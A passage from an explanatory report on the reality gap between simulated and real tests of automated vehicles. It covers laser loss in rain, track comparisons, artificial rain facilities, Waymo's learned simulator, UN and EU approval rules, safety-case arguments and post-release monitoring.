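| Perception: distance at which the software detects the van | 20 m | 16.7 m |
| Decision: distance left when braking starts, half a second later | 14.4 m | 11.2 m |
| Motion: result, if the car needs 12.3 m to brake | Stops 2.1 m short | Hits the van at about 12 km/h |

At 30 km/h, the same error is harmless because the car needs 11.1 metres to react and stop, which leaves more than five metres to spare even on the real road.

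The simulator could represent the van as a plain grey box and still give the right result at 40 km/h, as long as the box had the right size and reflectivity and the simulated laser lost 30% of its points. Without that loss, it could give the wrong result even if it showed every raindrop on the van. Appearance matters more for software that uses cameras, but even there, how realistic an image looks to a person is a poor guide. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images that look similar can still produce different responses inside a learned model, which can then lead to different driving decisions.

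A test that gives the planning software a list of nearby objects leaves out sensing and perception, so it can't reveal an error like this one.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose the simulator omits the effect of rain on the laser but also underestimates the road's grip, so that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The simulated car then needs 21 metres to stop and hits the van, as the real one does. If an engineer corrects only the grip, the simulated car stops before reaching the van, so the simulator gives the wrong result even though it has become more accurate.

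A tester can find which errors matter by changing one property at a time in the simulator. With the correct grip, the car in this example hits the van once rain removes more than about 20% of the laser points. The tester then only needs to measure whether real rain removes more or less than that, which is much easier than deciding whether the simulated rain is realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend such controlled changes, including changing several properties at once to find out when errors amplify each other or cancel out.

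### What 235 studies measured

For a review of research on the reality gap in driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026. They found 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards, of which 235 met their criteria. Of these, 76% propose ways to reduce the gap, and 94% report some measurement or validation.

Those measurements mostly cover only part of the chain from sensor to outcome:

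| What the studies compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or the path taken | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from at least two of these four families. Nine used at least three, and three used all four. In the stalled-van example, a study of perception alone would show that the real car detects the van 3.3 metres later than the simulated car does, but not whether it stops in time. A study of collisions alone would show that the verdicts differ, but not why, or whether they would still differ at 30 km/h.

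Measuring two parts of the chain doesn't prove that an error in one caused the difference in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues couldn't determine from their data how many studies had traced an error through to a test verdict. Of the 235 studies, 89 had no driving function under test, only a simulator, a test rig or a model of traffic, so they couldn't show whether a car would pass or fail. The effect of the reality gap on verdicts is therefore largely unknown, and it may not be small.

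The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and companies may have made extensive comparisons that they never published. Other researchers can't easily add the missing measurements to the published studies, because 80% of those studies report no public code, data or other test material.

### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car and compared the verdicts. The car ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still a good example of how to make such a comparison.

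The researchers scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and rebuilt it in a simulator. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

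Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues picked seven cases and repeated them on the track in 23 runs, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations, since five of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track, including one collision. It is harder to judge how far to trust a simulated pass. One of the 15 runs it predicted to be safe was unsafe on the track, and even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be 0.2% to 32%.

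Simulated passes also far outnumber simulated failures. If one in 15 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, those unsafe passes would make up 6.5% of all cases, while the dangers that the simulator correctly identified would make up only 1.25%. The true rate is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for their similarity to failures. But even if it were one in 150, about a third of the cases that are unsafe on the track would be among the passes.

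The simulator missed an unsafe run in a case where the simulated car stayed an apparently comfortable 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. That was further away than in one of the two cases surrounded by safe ones. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one run and stayed above 5.7 metres in the other two. The case's similarity to known failures suggested a risk that the simulated distance did not.

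Some of these differences came from how the researchers staged the tests. For example, a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate such differences from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual movements from four track recordings and simulated each of them five times. They measured the largest mismatch between two journeys, counting a metre of displacement the same as a second of delay. This mismatch was about 5 to 11 between real and simulated journeys, and about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same case. The average mismatch over a whole journey was only about 1 between real and simulated journeys, but an average can hide a large mismatch at the moment that determines whether the car collides.

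When the researchers replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs, they attributed four to planning failures, in which the software alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The remaining run ended in the collision, after a perception failure in which the software missed the dummy for at least a second. If these diagnoses are right, more realistic simulated images alone might not have reproduced most of the failures.

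Comparisons like this are rare partly because they take so much work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day to complete around 25 runs.

### When simulators disagree

Running the same test in a second simulator costs far less than a day on a track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes an attempt to repeat tests of driver-assistance software in two industrial simulators, PreScan, which concentrates on vehicle mechanics, and Pro-SiVIC, which concentrates on sensors. A program used three scores to search for dangerous situations, and its results were not fully consistent between the simulators. The paper suggests that dropping one of the scores would bring the results closer, because scores that depend on a particular sensor model are likely to vary between simulators.

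*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used several simulators during its search for tests that the same driving system fails in all of them. This found shared failures more effectively than searching in one simulator. Many failures occurred only in the Udacity simulator, and the paper recommends that testers specify the vehicle's characteristics along with each scenario. Testers can also search for cases where simulators disagree, then look for conditions those cases share.

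If two simulators give different results on the same test, at least one is wrong about the real car, but both may be wrong even when their results match. Suppose each simulator passes 10% of the tests that the real car would fail. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 1% of these tests. But if half of each simulator's errors come from a shared tyre model, both will wrongly pass more than 5%. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want simulator developers to document which components and assumptions their products share. They also note that the reported benefits of using several simulators don't establish that a result the simulators agree on will match a physical test.

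### Rain that doesn't match its label

Comparing a simulation with a real test is only as reliable as the real test. Cars on test tracks often drive through artificial rain sprayed from overhead nozzles. Testers describe this rain with a single number, such as 10 millimetres an hour. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, measured the physical spray that a car's sensors would meet in such a facility.

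With the nozzles set to "drizzle", rain was measured at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. Average rainfall along different paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour. A developer whose operational design domain (ODD) allowed up to 2.5 millimetres an hour would have been testing far outside it.

Other facilities have similar problems. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a German site where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2.

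Even rain of the correct intensity can affect a laser scanner differently if its drops are the wrong size. In natural rain, larger drops generally fall faster. The artificial rain contained many small, slow drops. If all drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, the amount of water in each drop is proportional to D³, and the area with which it blocks a laser beam is proportional to D². For rainfall of intensity R, this gives

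total blocking area in the air ∝ R / (D × v).

For the same rain gauge reading, drops that are half as wide and fall half as fast block four times as much of the beam.

Xia and colleagues compared the artificial drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. They gave each point on a path a realism score w and calculated an equivalent rainfall for the whole path:

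equivalent rainfall = Σ wR / Σ w.

Equivalent rainfall is an average that gives less weight to points with unrealistic drops. The two paths with the heaviest rain had mean rainfalls of 15.8 and 15.2 millimetres an hour but equivalent rainfalls of 13.2 and 13.0. Their realism scores were 0.23 and 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers then placed a dummy 20 metres from a laser scanner and compared the number and strength of the returns with data from natural rain. On those two paths, the returns were near or below the bottom of the natural range, which fits the idea that small, slow drops block more light. But realistic drops didn't guarantee a realistic effect on the sensor. The path with the most realistic drops, scoring 0.69, had far more laser points on the dummy than there would be in natural rain.

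Xia and colleagues preferred two other paths, with equivalent rainfalls of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres an hour, because the rain along them was steadier and the laser returns were closer to those in natural rain. The drops on these paths still did not closely match natural rain, scoring only 0.43 and 0.46. The study covers only one facility, one nozzle setting and one kind of sensor. Still, it shows that a tester could set a simulator and a test track to the same rainfall, get different results and wrongly blame the simulator.

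### Calibration, reconstruction and real equipment

The most direct way to reduce the reality gap is *calibration*, in which engineers adjust the simulator until it matches real measurements. Calibration can hide one error by introducing another. Suppose a real car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. An engineer leaves out the reaction time, then lowers the simulated deceleration to about 3.4 so that the stopping distance is correct at 40 km/h.

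| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.9 m | 4.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 17.9 m | 17.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 36.1 m | 40.3 m |

The simulator's predictions are exactly right at the calibration speed, too optimistic at lower speeds and too pessimistic at higher ones. Tests at several speeds would reveal this error. But even thorough calibration on wet asphalt does not cover wet cobbles.

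In *reconstruction*, engineers use driving recordings, accident reports or maps to rebuild a real event, as 28 of the studies in the mapping did. This gives the simulator a real road layout and real movements, but a recording doesn't show what was behind the van or, as with replay, how its driver would have reacted to a different car. One common method represents the scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to camera pictures. Its images deteriorate when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera filmed the scene from there.

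Another 56 studies combined real equipment with simulation. When a physical car is tested with a virtual van, the car's tyres, brakes and computer are real, but the van reflects no laser light, so software has to add it to the car's sensor data. The tester again needs models of how rain weakens the laser returns and how the van's driver behaves.

Engineers can combine these methods, but each improvement leaves the other errors in place. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that other drivers in a simulation can still react unrealistically even when the sensor model is more accurate. Updating the simulator can also improve its match with reality in some conditions and change it in others, so engineers may have to repeat some earlier comparisons.

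### Simulators that learn from video

Reconstruction requires a recording, and few recordings exist of rare events such as a car meeting an elephant. Learned simulators can generate such scenes from patterns in existing data. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that generates interactive three-dimensional environments.

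Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, which contain far more kinds of events than Waymo's cars have encountered. Waymo then trained it further to generate camera images along with laser data in the same form as data from Waymo's scanners. An engineer can ask in words for snow or a tornado, change the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or specify how the simulated car drives. The scene responds to the car's actions, so the simulator can show what might have happened if the car in a recorded drive had taken a different route.

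Waymo's examples include a lion, a lorry blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and laser data a Waymo car would receive. The scene is then real, but the model still generates the laser data, because a dashcam has no laser to measure distances.

Waymo calls its generated scenes "hyper-realistic", but its announcement contains only demonstrations, with no figures on how closely the generated data match real sensor data or how often a car behaves the same way in simulated and real versions of the same situation. Waymo may have made these comparisons internally, but until it publishes them, outsiders can judge little more than how the scenes look, which is a poor guide to how a car will behave in them.

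Waymo could check the model fairly easily on ordinary scenes. It could take a recorded drive that was not used to train the model, give the model only the camera images, and compare the generated laser data with the recorded data. It could then run the driving software on both versions of the drive and compare when the software detected each obstacle.

Engineers have no recording to compare with a simulated scene that has never occurred. They can still check whether the scene is consistent, for instance whether an elephant is at the same distance in the camera and laser data and stays the same size as it walks behind a tree. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking agreement between sensors, consistency over time, new viewpoints and the reactions of other road users. These checks can expose faults, but a scene that passes them may still be wrong. For example, a generated flood can be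 consistent and still reflect too much laser light, so that the car detects water in simulation that it would miss on a real street.

Engineers can sometimes check part of a simulated scene against the real world. For example, they could point a laser scanner at an elephant in a zoo and compare the returns with the simulated ones. That would test the simulated sensor data, but not whether the simulated elephant reacts realistically to an approaching car.

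Using the same model for training and testing creates a further complication. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo's driving software trains on rare cases in these generated worlds. Waymo also says the model can help create a more rigorous safety benchmark. If the software trains on generated elephants and then passes a test with generated elephants, it may have learned to recognise only those the model produces. Lambertenghi and colleagues want developers to keep the data for such checks separate from the data they use to train the simulator and the driving software.

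Learned simulators are still valuable for finding faults. If a car drives into generated floodwater, engineers must first confirm that the scene contains what they requested. They can then investigate whether the car's software or the scene caused the failure. A pass is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether the generated flood was as difficult as a real one.

### From ordinary cases to rare ones

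A developer might reply that nobody has to check every rare scene, because a simulator that matches reality in thousands of ordinary cases has presumably captured how cars, sensors and roads work, and the same principles apply in rare cases.

A simulator can sometimes be trusted in situations where nobody has checked it against the real world. A car's braking distance depends on its speed and the road's grip, whether the obstacle is a van or an elephant, so an engineer who has checked simulated braking on wet roads at many speeds doesn't have to check it again for every animal. Engineering relies on this kind of extrapolation, and without it a simulator could only reproduce tests that somebody had already run.

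Agreement on ordinary cases can be much weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulator can match almost every real verdict and still miss every real failure. Testers learn more from cases in which the car nearly fails, where a small error can change the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want published comparisons to report these cases separately from routine ones.

Statistical methods alone can't show that agreement between simulated and real runs extends to rare cases. Even 1,000 pairs of real and simulated runs without a disagreement are evidence only about the mix of situations they came from, and the runs probably won't include very rare situations. *Conformal prediction*, a method that uses such pairs to put an error range around new simulated results, has a similar limit. Its standard guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same mix as the pairs, and it generally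 applies on average across cases rather than to each one.

Extrapolation is most convincing when the developer can explain why the same mechanism will still apply. As rain gets heavier, more drops cross the laser beam, and a model based on the size and number of drops can probably predict the effect. But once the water on the road is deep enough, a tyre can ride up on it and lose almost all its grip. Even thousands of accurate simulations in light rain would not show how the car behaves then.

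A developer can test a simulator's extrapolation by predicting a result before measuring it. For example, the developer might calibrate the simulator for rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, predict where a car will stop in rain of 20 millimetres an hour, and then test the car on a track. A correct prediction would support using the simulator for rain of 20 millimetres an hour, and perhaps somewhat more, but not for a flooded road.

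It is harder to judge whether a simulated situation behaves like the real one when the simulator is learned, because its predictions come from patterns in its training data rather than a formula that an engineer can examine. Accurate results on ordinary wet streets may mean that it has learned how laser light reflects from wet surfaces in general, or only that it was trained on many wet streets. To find out which, its developers could withhold all recordings of one kind of event, such as flooded roads, from its training and compare the floods it generates with those recordings. A close match would be evidence that the simulator can handle some events missing from its training data, but it might still fail on events less similar to that data, such as an elephant on the road.

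## What regulators and safety arguments accept as evidence

An approval authority judges a developer's safety argument, because it can't check every prediction a simulator makes and nobody could test every situation. The developer explains which situations matter, how the system performed in them and why the tests are believable, and commits to watching for surprises after release. Simulated results support only some steps of that argument.

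### How the UN method combines evidence

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Its experts have developed a "multi-pillar" method for automated driving, in which different kinds of evidence compensate for each other's weaknesses. For the driverless taxi in the old town, they might divide the work like this:

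| Pillar | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether engineers looked for hazards and followed up faults | How the taxi drives |
| Virtual tests | How the taxi responds to thousands of vans at wet junctions | Whether a real taxi would respond in the same way |
| Track tests | How real sensors and brakes perform in chosen cases | Situations too varied or dangerous to stage |
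| Road tests | How the taxi copes with traffic that nobody staged | Events too rare to meet in a few months |
| Monitoring after release | Which situations the developer overlooked | Harm that occurs before a repair |

UNECE's new regulation on automated driving systems builds on this method. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do so in a *safety case*, a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. They also need a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these two elements and on monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

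Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation as requiring assessors to verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. The manufacturer must explain the method, metrics and targets it used to decide that it had covered the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries reasonably well. In the quoted passages, the manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, so two companies could both reach 100% coverage with very different lists of situations.

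Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, says that miles driven are not evidence. The passages it quotes don't support this, since they name real-world testing as one of three testing pillars. They do support the weaker claim that a mileage total alone is not enough.

A manufacturer that chooses its own scenarios might leave out difficult ones. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering organisation that writes vehicle standards, proposed that assessors be able to name missing scenarios, request evidence about them and vary the manufacturer's tests to check that its evidence is representative (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). For the old-town taxi, an assessor might ask for a scenario with a horse or move the hedge half a metre. Such changes could reveal that the manufacturer had tuned its software to the listed cases.

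### Whether the UN regulation is in force

The forum voted for the rules on 24 June 2026, but they can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object to the rules, draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation is considered adopted and enters into force. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

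The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That looks unlikely. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote, and all of those approved the regulation, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under the agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks.

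The United States, Canada and China belong to a different, 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. They voted for the same requirements as a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give its reasons if it can't. An American manufacturer therefore has no new duty until the United States changes its own rules.

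### What European rules add

The European Union has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. The version of Regulation 2022/1426 that the European Commission adopted in 2022 covers vehicles operating in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, and the regulation includes criteria for judging virtual test results. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

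In Germany, an authority first approves the vehicle together with its operational design domain (ODD), and a separate decision then approves a particular operating area. The area approval compares the ODD with the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions the vehicle will really meet. *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers already use simulation for the vehicle approval, but that simulation plays no part in approving areas.

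Hartmann and colleagues propose a way to simulate that comparison. Their example is a freight village in Bremen, where driverless trucks are to carry containers along two routes of about three kilometres. A simulated vehicle with adjustable sensors drives a route in generated traffic. The program counts how many camera pixels, laser points and radar points land on each road user, and treats a count above a threshold as enough for detection. Repeating this with different sensors shows which set-ups suit the area.

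The method assumes that the vehicle's perception software uses the laser points well, because this was already checked when the vehicle was approved. An error can therefore pass from one approval to the next. If neither the manufacturer's simulator nor the area simulation removes the laser points that would be lost in rain, both decisions will rest on the same mistake.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers but cannot approve them, accepts virtual evidence for narrower questions. In its protocol for far-side crashes, which throw an occupant towards the opposite side of the car, manufacturers simulate several impacts and repeat some physically. Simulated results count only if they closely enough match the measurements from the crash-test dummy.

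For automatic braking, Euro NCAP has also let manufacturers predict their scores and then checked a sample of the predictions. If a manufacturer predicts 10 points for the sampled tests and the car earns 9, Euro NCAP multiplies the whole predicted score by 0.9. This assumes that the unchecked predictions are wrong by about the same proportion as those in the sample. That may be reasonable for a rating based on a fixed grid of speeds, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about rare failures, which the sample would probably miss.

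### What a credibility assessment documents

A *credibility assessment* is a documented check that a simulator is good enough for the particular claim its results support. Hartmann and colleagues list five properties that manufacturers should examine under the EU regulation. The junction examples here are invented.

| Property | Question | Possible evidence for the wet junction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator do, and what are the risks of relying on it? | It models wet asphalt but not wet cobbles |
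| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce measurements? | Simulated stopping distances are within half a metre of those on a track |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Calculating twice as many steps per second doesn't change the verdict |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | A second team gets the same results from the same instructions |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this ODD and this assessment? | It includes every kind of junction on the taxi's routes |

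The manufacturer must also show that the data used to validate the models cover the functions it simulates. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no criteria for this. One manufacturer could offer ten stops on a dry road as proof that its braking model is valid, another 500 stops on six surfaces, and each assessor would have to decide what was enough. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on the subject.

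A June 2026 proposal for the UN global technical regulation would have manufacturers document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). At a May workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, participants still needed to agree on how to handle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

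The conditions for which a simulator is valid are separate from the car's ODD. Under a proposed explanation of the UN text, assessors may run their own confirmatory tests virtually, inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it, but should stay within the simulator's capabilities (GlobalAutoRegs). The old-town taxi may drive normally only in rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour, but in the cloudburst described earlier it was still parking in rain of 7.5 millimetres an hour. A simulator validated only for rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour would be adequate for testing the taxi's normal driving but not that parking manoeuvre.

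### Which simulated tests to repeat physically

Suppose a developer has simulated 10,000 junction cases and can repeat only 40 on a track. If all 40 were routine, the track results would probably match the simulation and reveal little. A better selection might contain ten routine cases, twenty in which the simulated car only just stopped in time, and ten that the assessor picks without warning. The near-failures show whether small simulation errors change a pass to a fail or the reverse, and the assessor's choices make it harder for the developer to prepare the simulator for the check.

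The developer can use the measured differences to set a stricter pass mark for the cases that nobody repeats. Suppose that in twenty close cases the simulated car stops on average 0.4 metres further from the van than the real one, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If they follow a bell curve, a simulated gap of

0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 metres

means that the real car stops short of the van about 98% of the time. A failure rate of one in a million would require a gap of about 2.8 metres. It would also require the bell curve to hold nearly five standard deviations from the average, and twenty repeats can't confirm that.

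The margin applies only where the causes of the error stay the same. A developer who repeated tests at 20, 30 and 40 km/h on wet asphalt can reasonably use it at 35 km/h on the same surface. The developer would need a physical reason to expect similar errors at 60 km/h, and would need new measurements to use the margin on cobbles.

### A short safety argument

An authority sees these results inside a safety case. Suppose that the taxi company claims its cars will fail to give way at no more than one in a million junctions in the old town. Its argument could have five steps:

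| Step | Evidence | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD describes the conditions the taxis will meet | Maps, weather archives | **Representativeness:** the town has no important condition outside the ODD |
| The scenario list includes the ways a taxi could fail to give way | Hazard analysis, recorded driving | **Representativeness:** unlisted situations are very rare or harmless |
| The taxi rarely fails in the listed scenarios | Simulated tests | Coverage: untested values behave like tested ones |
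| A real taxi would get the same verdicts | Track tests, credibility assessment | Fidelity: the match extends to cases nobody repeated |
| The total, weighted by real frequencies, is below one in a million | Traffic records | **Representativeness:** past frequencies will apply to driverless taxis |

Simulation provides most of the evidence for the third step and almost none for the other representativeness assumptions. Another year of simulation would strengthen that step and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

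The second row is usually the hardest to support. Suppose the company reserves 0.3 failures per million junction approaches for unlisted situations. If it assumes that a taxi fails in all of these situations, they must occur in no more than 0.3 per million approaches. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 10 million approaches without encountering one. If the company could show that its taxis handle 99% of unlisted situations safely, 100,000 such approaches would be enough, but it would need to support the 99% figure with evidence from situations it hadn't thought of.

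Reviewers can find such gaps by asking about the assumptions in the right-hand column. The University of York's SACE guidance, a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments, starts with the operating context and works towards verification. It also calls for a separate argument about what the system does when it leaves that context. A reviewer using this guidance would ask the taxi company how it decided that its description of the old town was complete enough, and what a taxi does when the description is wrong.

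The assurance objectives in SCSC-153B, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, include an appropriate test environment and an appropriate level of coverage. "Appropriate" leaves a lot to judgment, so a reviewer would have to ask which claim the environment and coverage are appropriate for, and who decided that.

University of York guidance on testing automated driving says developers must validate a simulation's fidelity and the representativeness of its results before using it as a major part of a safety case or to justify driving less on real roads. It adds that developers will always need some tests with real vehicles, because simulating known problems is a poor way to show that a car can handle unknown ones.

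### Why simulated and real miles don't add up

Combining the evidence by adding the distances would disrupt the calculation that Betschinske and colleagues set out. They use an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. Such a system can brake when nothing is in the way, and a following car may then run into it. In the example, this unintended braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

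If a country's vehicles together drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, they average M/A kilometres between collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, that is 6 million kilometres. A safety factor of two raises the target to 12 million kilometres between unintended stops.

The standard's example treats the stops as a *Poisson process*, in which events are independent and occur at a constant average rate per kilometre. If the system only just meets the target, the chance of driving d kilometres without one of these stops is e^(−d/12 million). This chance falls to 5% at about 36 million kilometres.

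Suppose that a developer drives 1 million real kilometres, simulates another 35 million and sees no unintended stop. The total is 36 million. But the simulator may lack the metal bridges and roadside reflections that cause false detections. If c is the rate of unintended stops in simulation divided by the real rate, the drives are worth only

1 + 35c million real kilometres.

If c is 1, the developer has met the target of one stop in 12 million kilometres. If c is 0.1, the evidence supports only one in 1.5 million, and if c is zero, one in about 330,000. To measure c, the developer has to count real unintended stops. At the target rate, observing ten would take about 120 million kilometres of real driving, more than three times the distance the simulation was meant to save.

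Simulated and real driving can still support the same claim if failure rates come from the simulator and exposure comes from road data. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish *microscopic risk*, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from *macroscopic risk*, the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Real driving is also needed to check for failures that appear in neither set of data. The review found that every method for reducing road testing had gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

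Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that level 3 systems, where a person must take over on request, need about as much real test driving as current level 2 systems, which a driver supervises constantly. Calculating the distance for higher levels the same way as for level 2 would give an infeasible target. The suggested amount may be sensible as one part of a safety case, but it can't demonstrate the overall, or macroscopic, risk by itself.

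### Monitoring as a continuing test

After release, the system meets real situations at their real frequencies, which makes its operation the most representative test available. ISO 21448 requires developers to monitor it, including by checking whether the risk they estimated at release was accurate. The UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. A developer can turn an unexpected event into a better set of tests in five steps:

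1. Record the sensor data, the software's decisions and what happened.
2. Reconstruct the event in the simulator and run the old software in it.
3. Vary the event and add the variants to the test suite.
4. Correct the estimate of how often such events occur.
5. Change the software and run the whole suite again before releasing it.

When developers reconstruct a road failure in simulation to test new software, they can easily neglect to run the old software as well. If the old software passes, the simulator is missing whatever caused the failure, so a pass by the new version is not evidence that it fixed the problem.

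Correcting the exposure estimate can matter as much as repairing the software. Suppose the taxi company expected a flooded junction once in 100,000 approaches, but its taxis meet 12 in their first 200,000. The new estimate is 6 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 10.5. If a taxi fails at one flooded junction in ten, floods cause 6 failures per million approaches instead of the expected 1. The safety case was therefore wrong even if the simulated failure rate in floods was right.

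Monitoring also misses some events. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record a near miss, so developers also need complaints, police reports and accounts from other road users. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, first responders moved some Waymo cars without the company knowing.

In its June 2026 recall over closed ramps and construction zones, Waymo followed at least part of this process by changing its software in response to events on the road. It is unclear from published accounts whether it reconstructed each event or revised its estimate of how often cars meet roadworks. The construction-zone incident in November illustrates the limits of such repairs. Roadworks vary so much that software can handle every reconstructed site and still fail at the next one, so testing the variants in step 3 matters more than copying the original event exactly.

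### Who meets the untested situations first

The obvious objection to relying on monitoring is that it exposes the public to untested situations before the developer has understood them. Unlike passengers in a driverless taxi, a cyclist who is hit by one never chose to use it, and she gains little if her accident leads to better tests.

Developers reply that they can release a system in stages, with few cars, low speeds, restricted areas or a safety driver. Hartmann and colleagues report that every level 4 vehicle in Germany still had a safety driver on board in 2025. A safety driver who takes over can prevent a crash, but then no one sees what the car would have done next. The developer has to simulate the remaining seconds to find out, and the result again depends on the simulator.

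A small fleet mainly reduces the harm that occurs after the first encounter with an unforeseen danger, since somebody is still present at that first encounter whatever the fleet's size. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million kilometres, each car drives 200 kilometres a day, and a repair takes ten days. Before the repair, a fleet of 100 cars will meet the situation an average of 0.2 more times and a fleet of 10,000 will meet it 20 more times, unless the company takes the cars off the road.

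The size of each new stage matters as well. If a fleet has driven n kilometres without a serious crash, the upper limit on its crash rate at 95% confidence is 3/n per kilometre. That record is consistent with an average of up to 3m/n serious crashes over the next m kilometres, which is 3 crashes if the next stage covers the same distance as all earlier stages combined and 30 if it covers ten times that distance. Evidence from design, track tests and simulation can justify a lower expectation, but then the decision to expand depends on how credible that evidence is.

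Staged release is reasonable for hazards that each car meets separately, provided the company recognises the first sign of trouble and is willing to stop. It works less well for problems that appear only in a large fleet. Fifty taxis at dark traffic lights would not have overwhelmed Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants. Before adding hundreds more taxis, a developer has to simulate the whole service, including the assistants, the phone network and the emergency hotline, and check the simulation against a drill.
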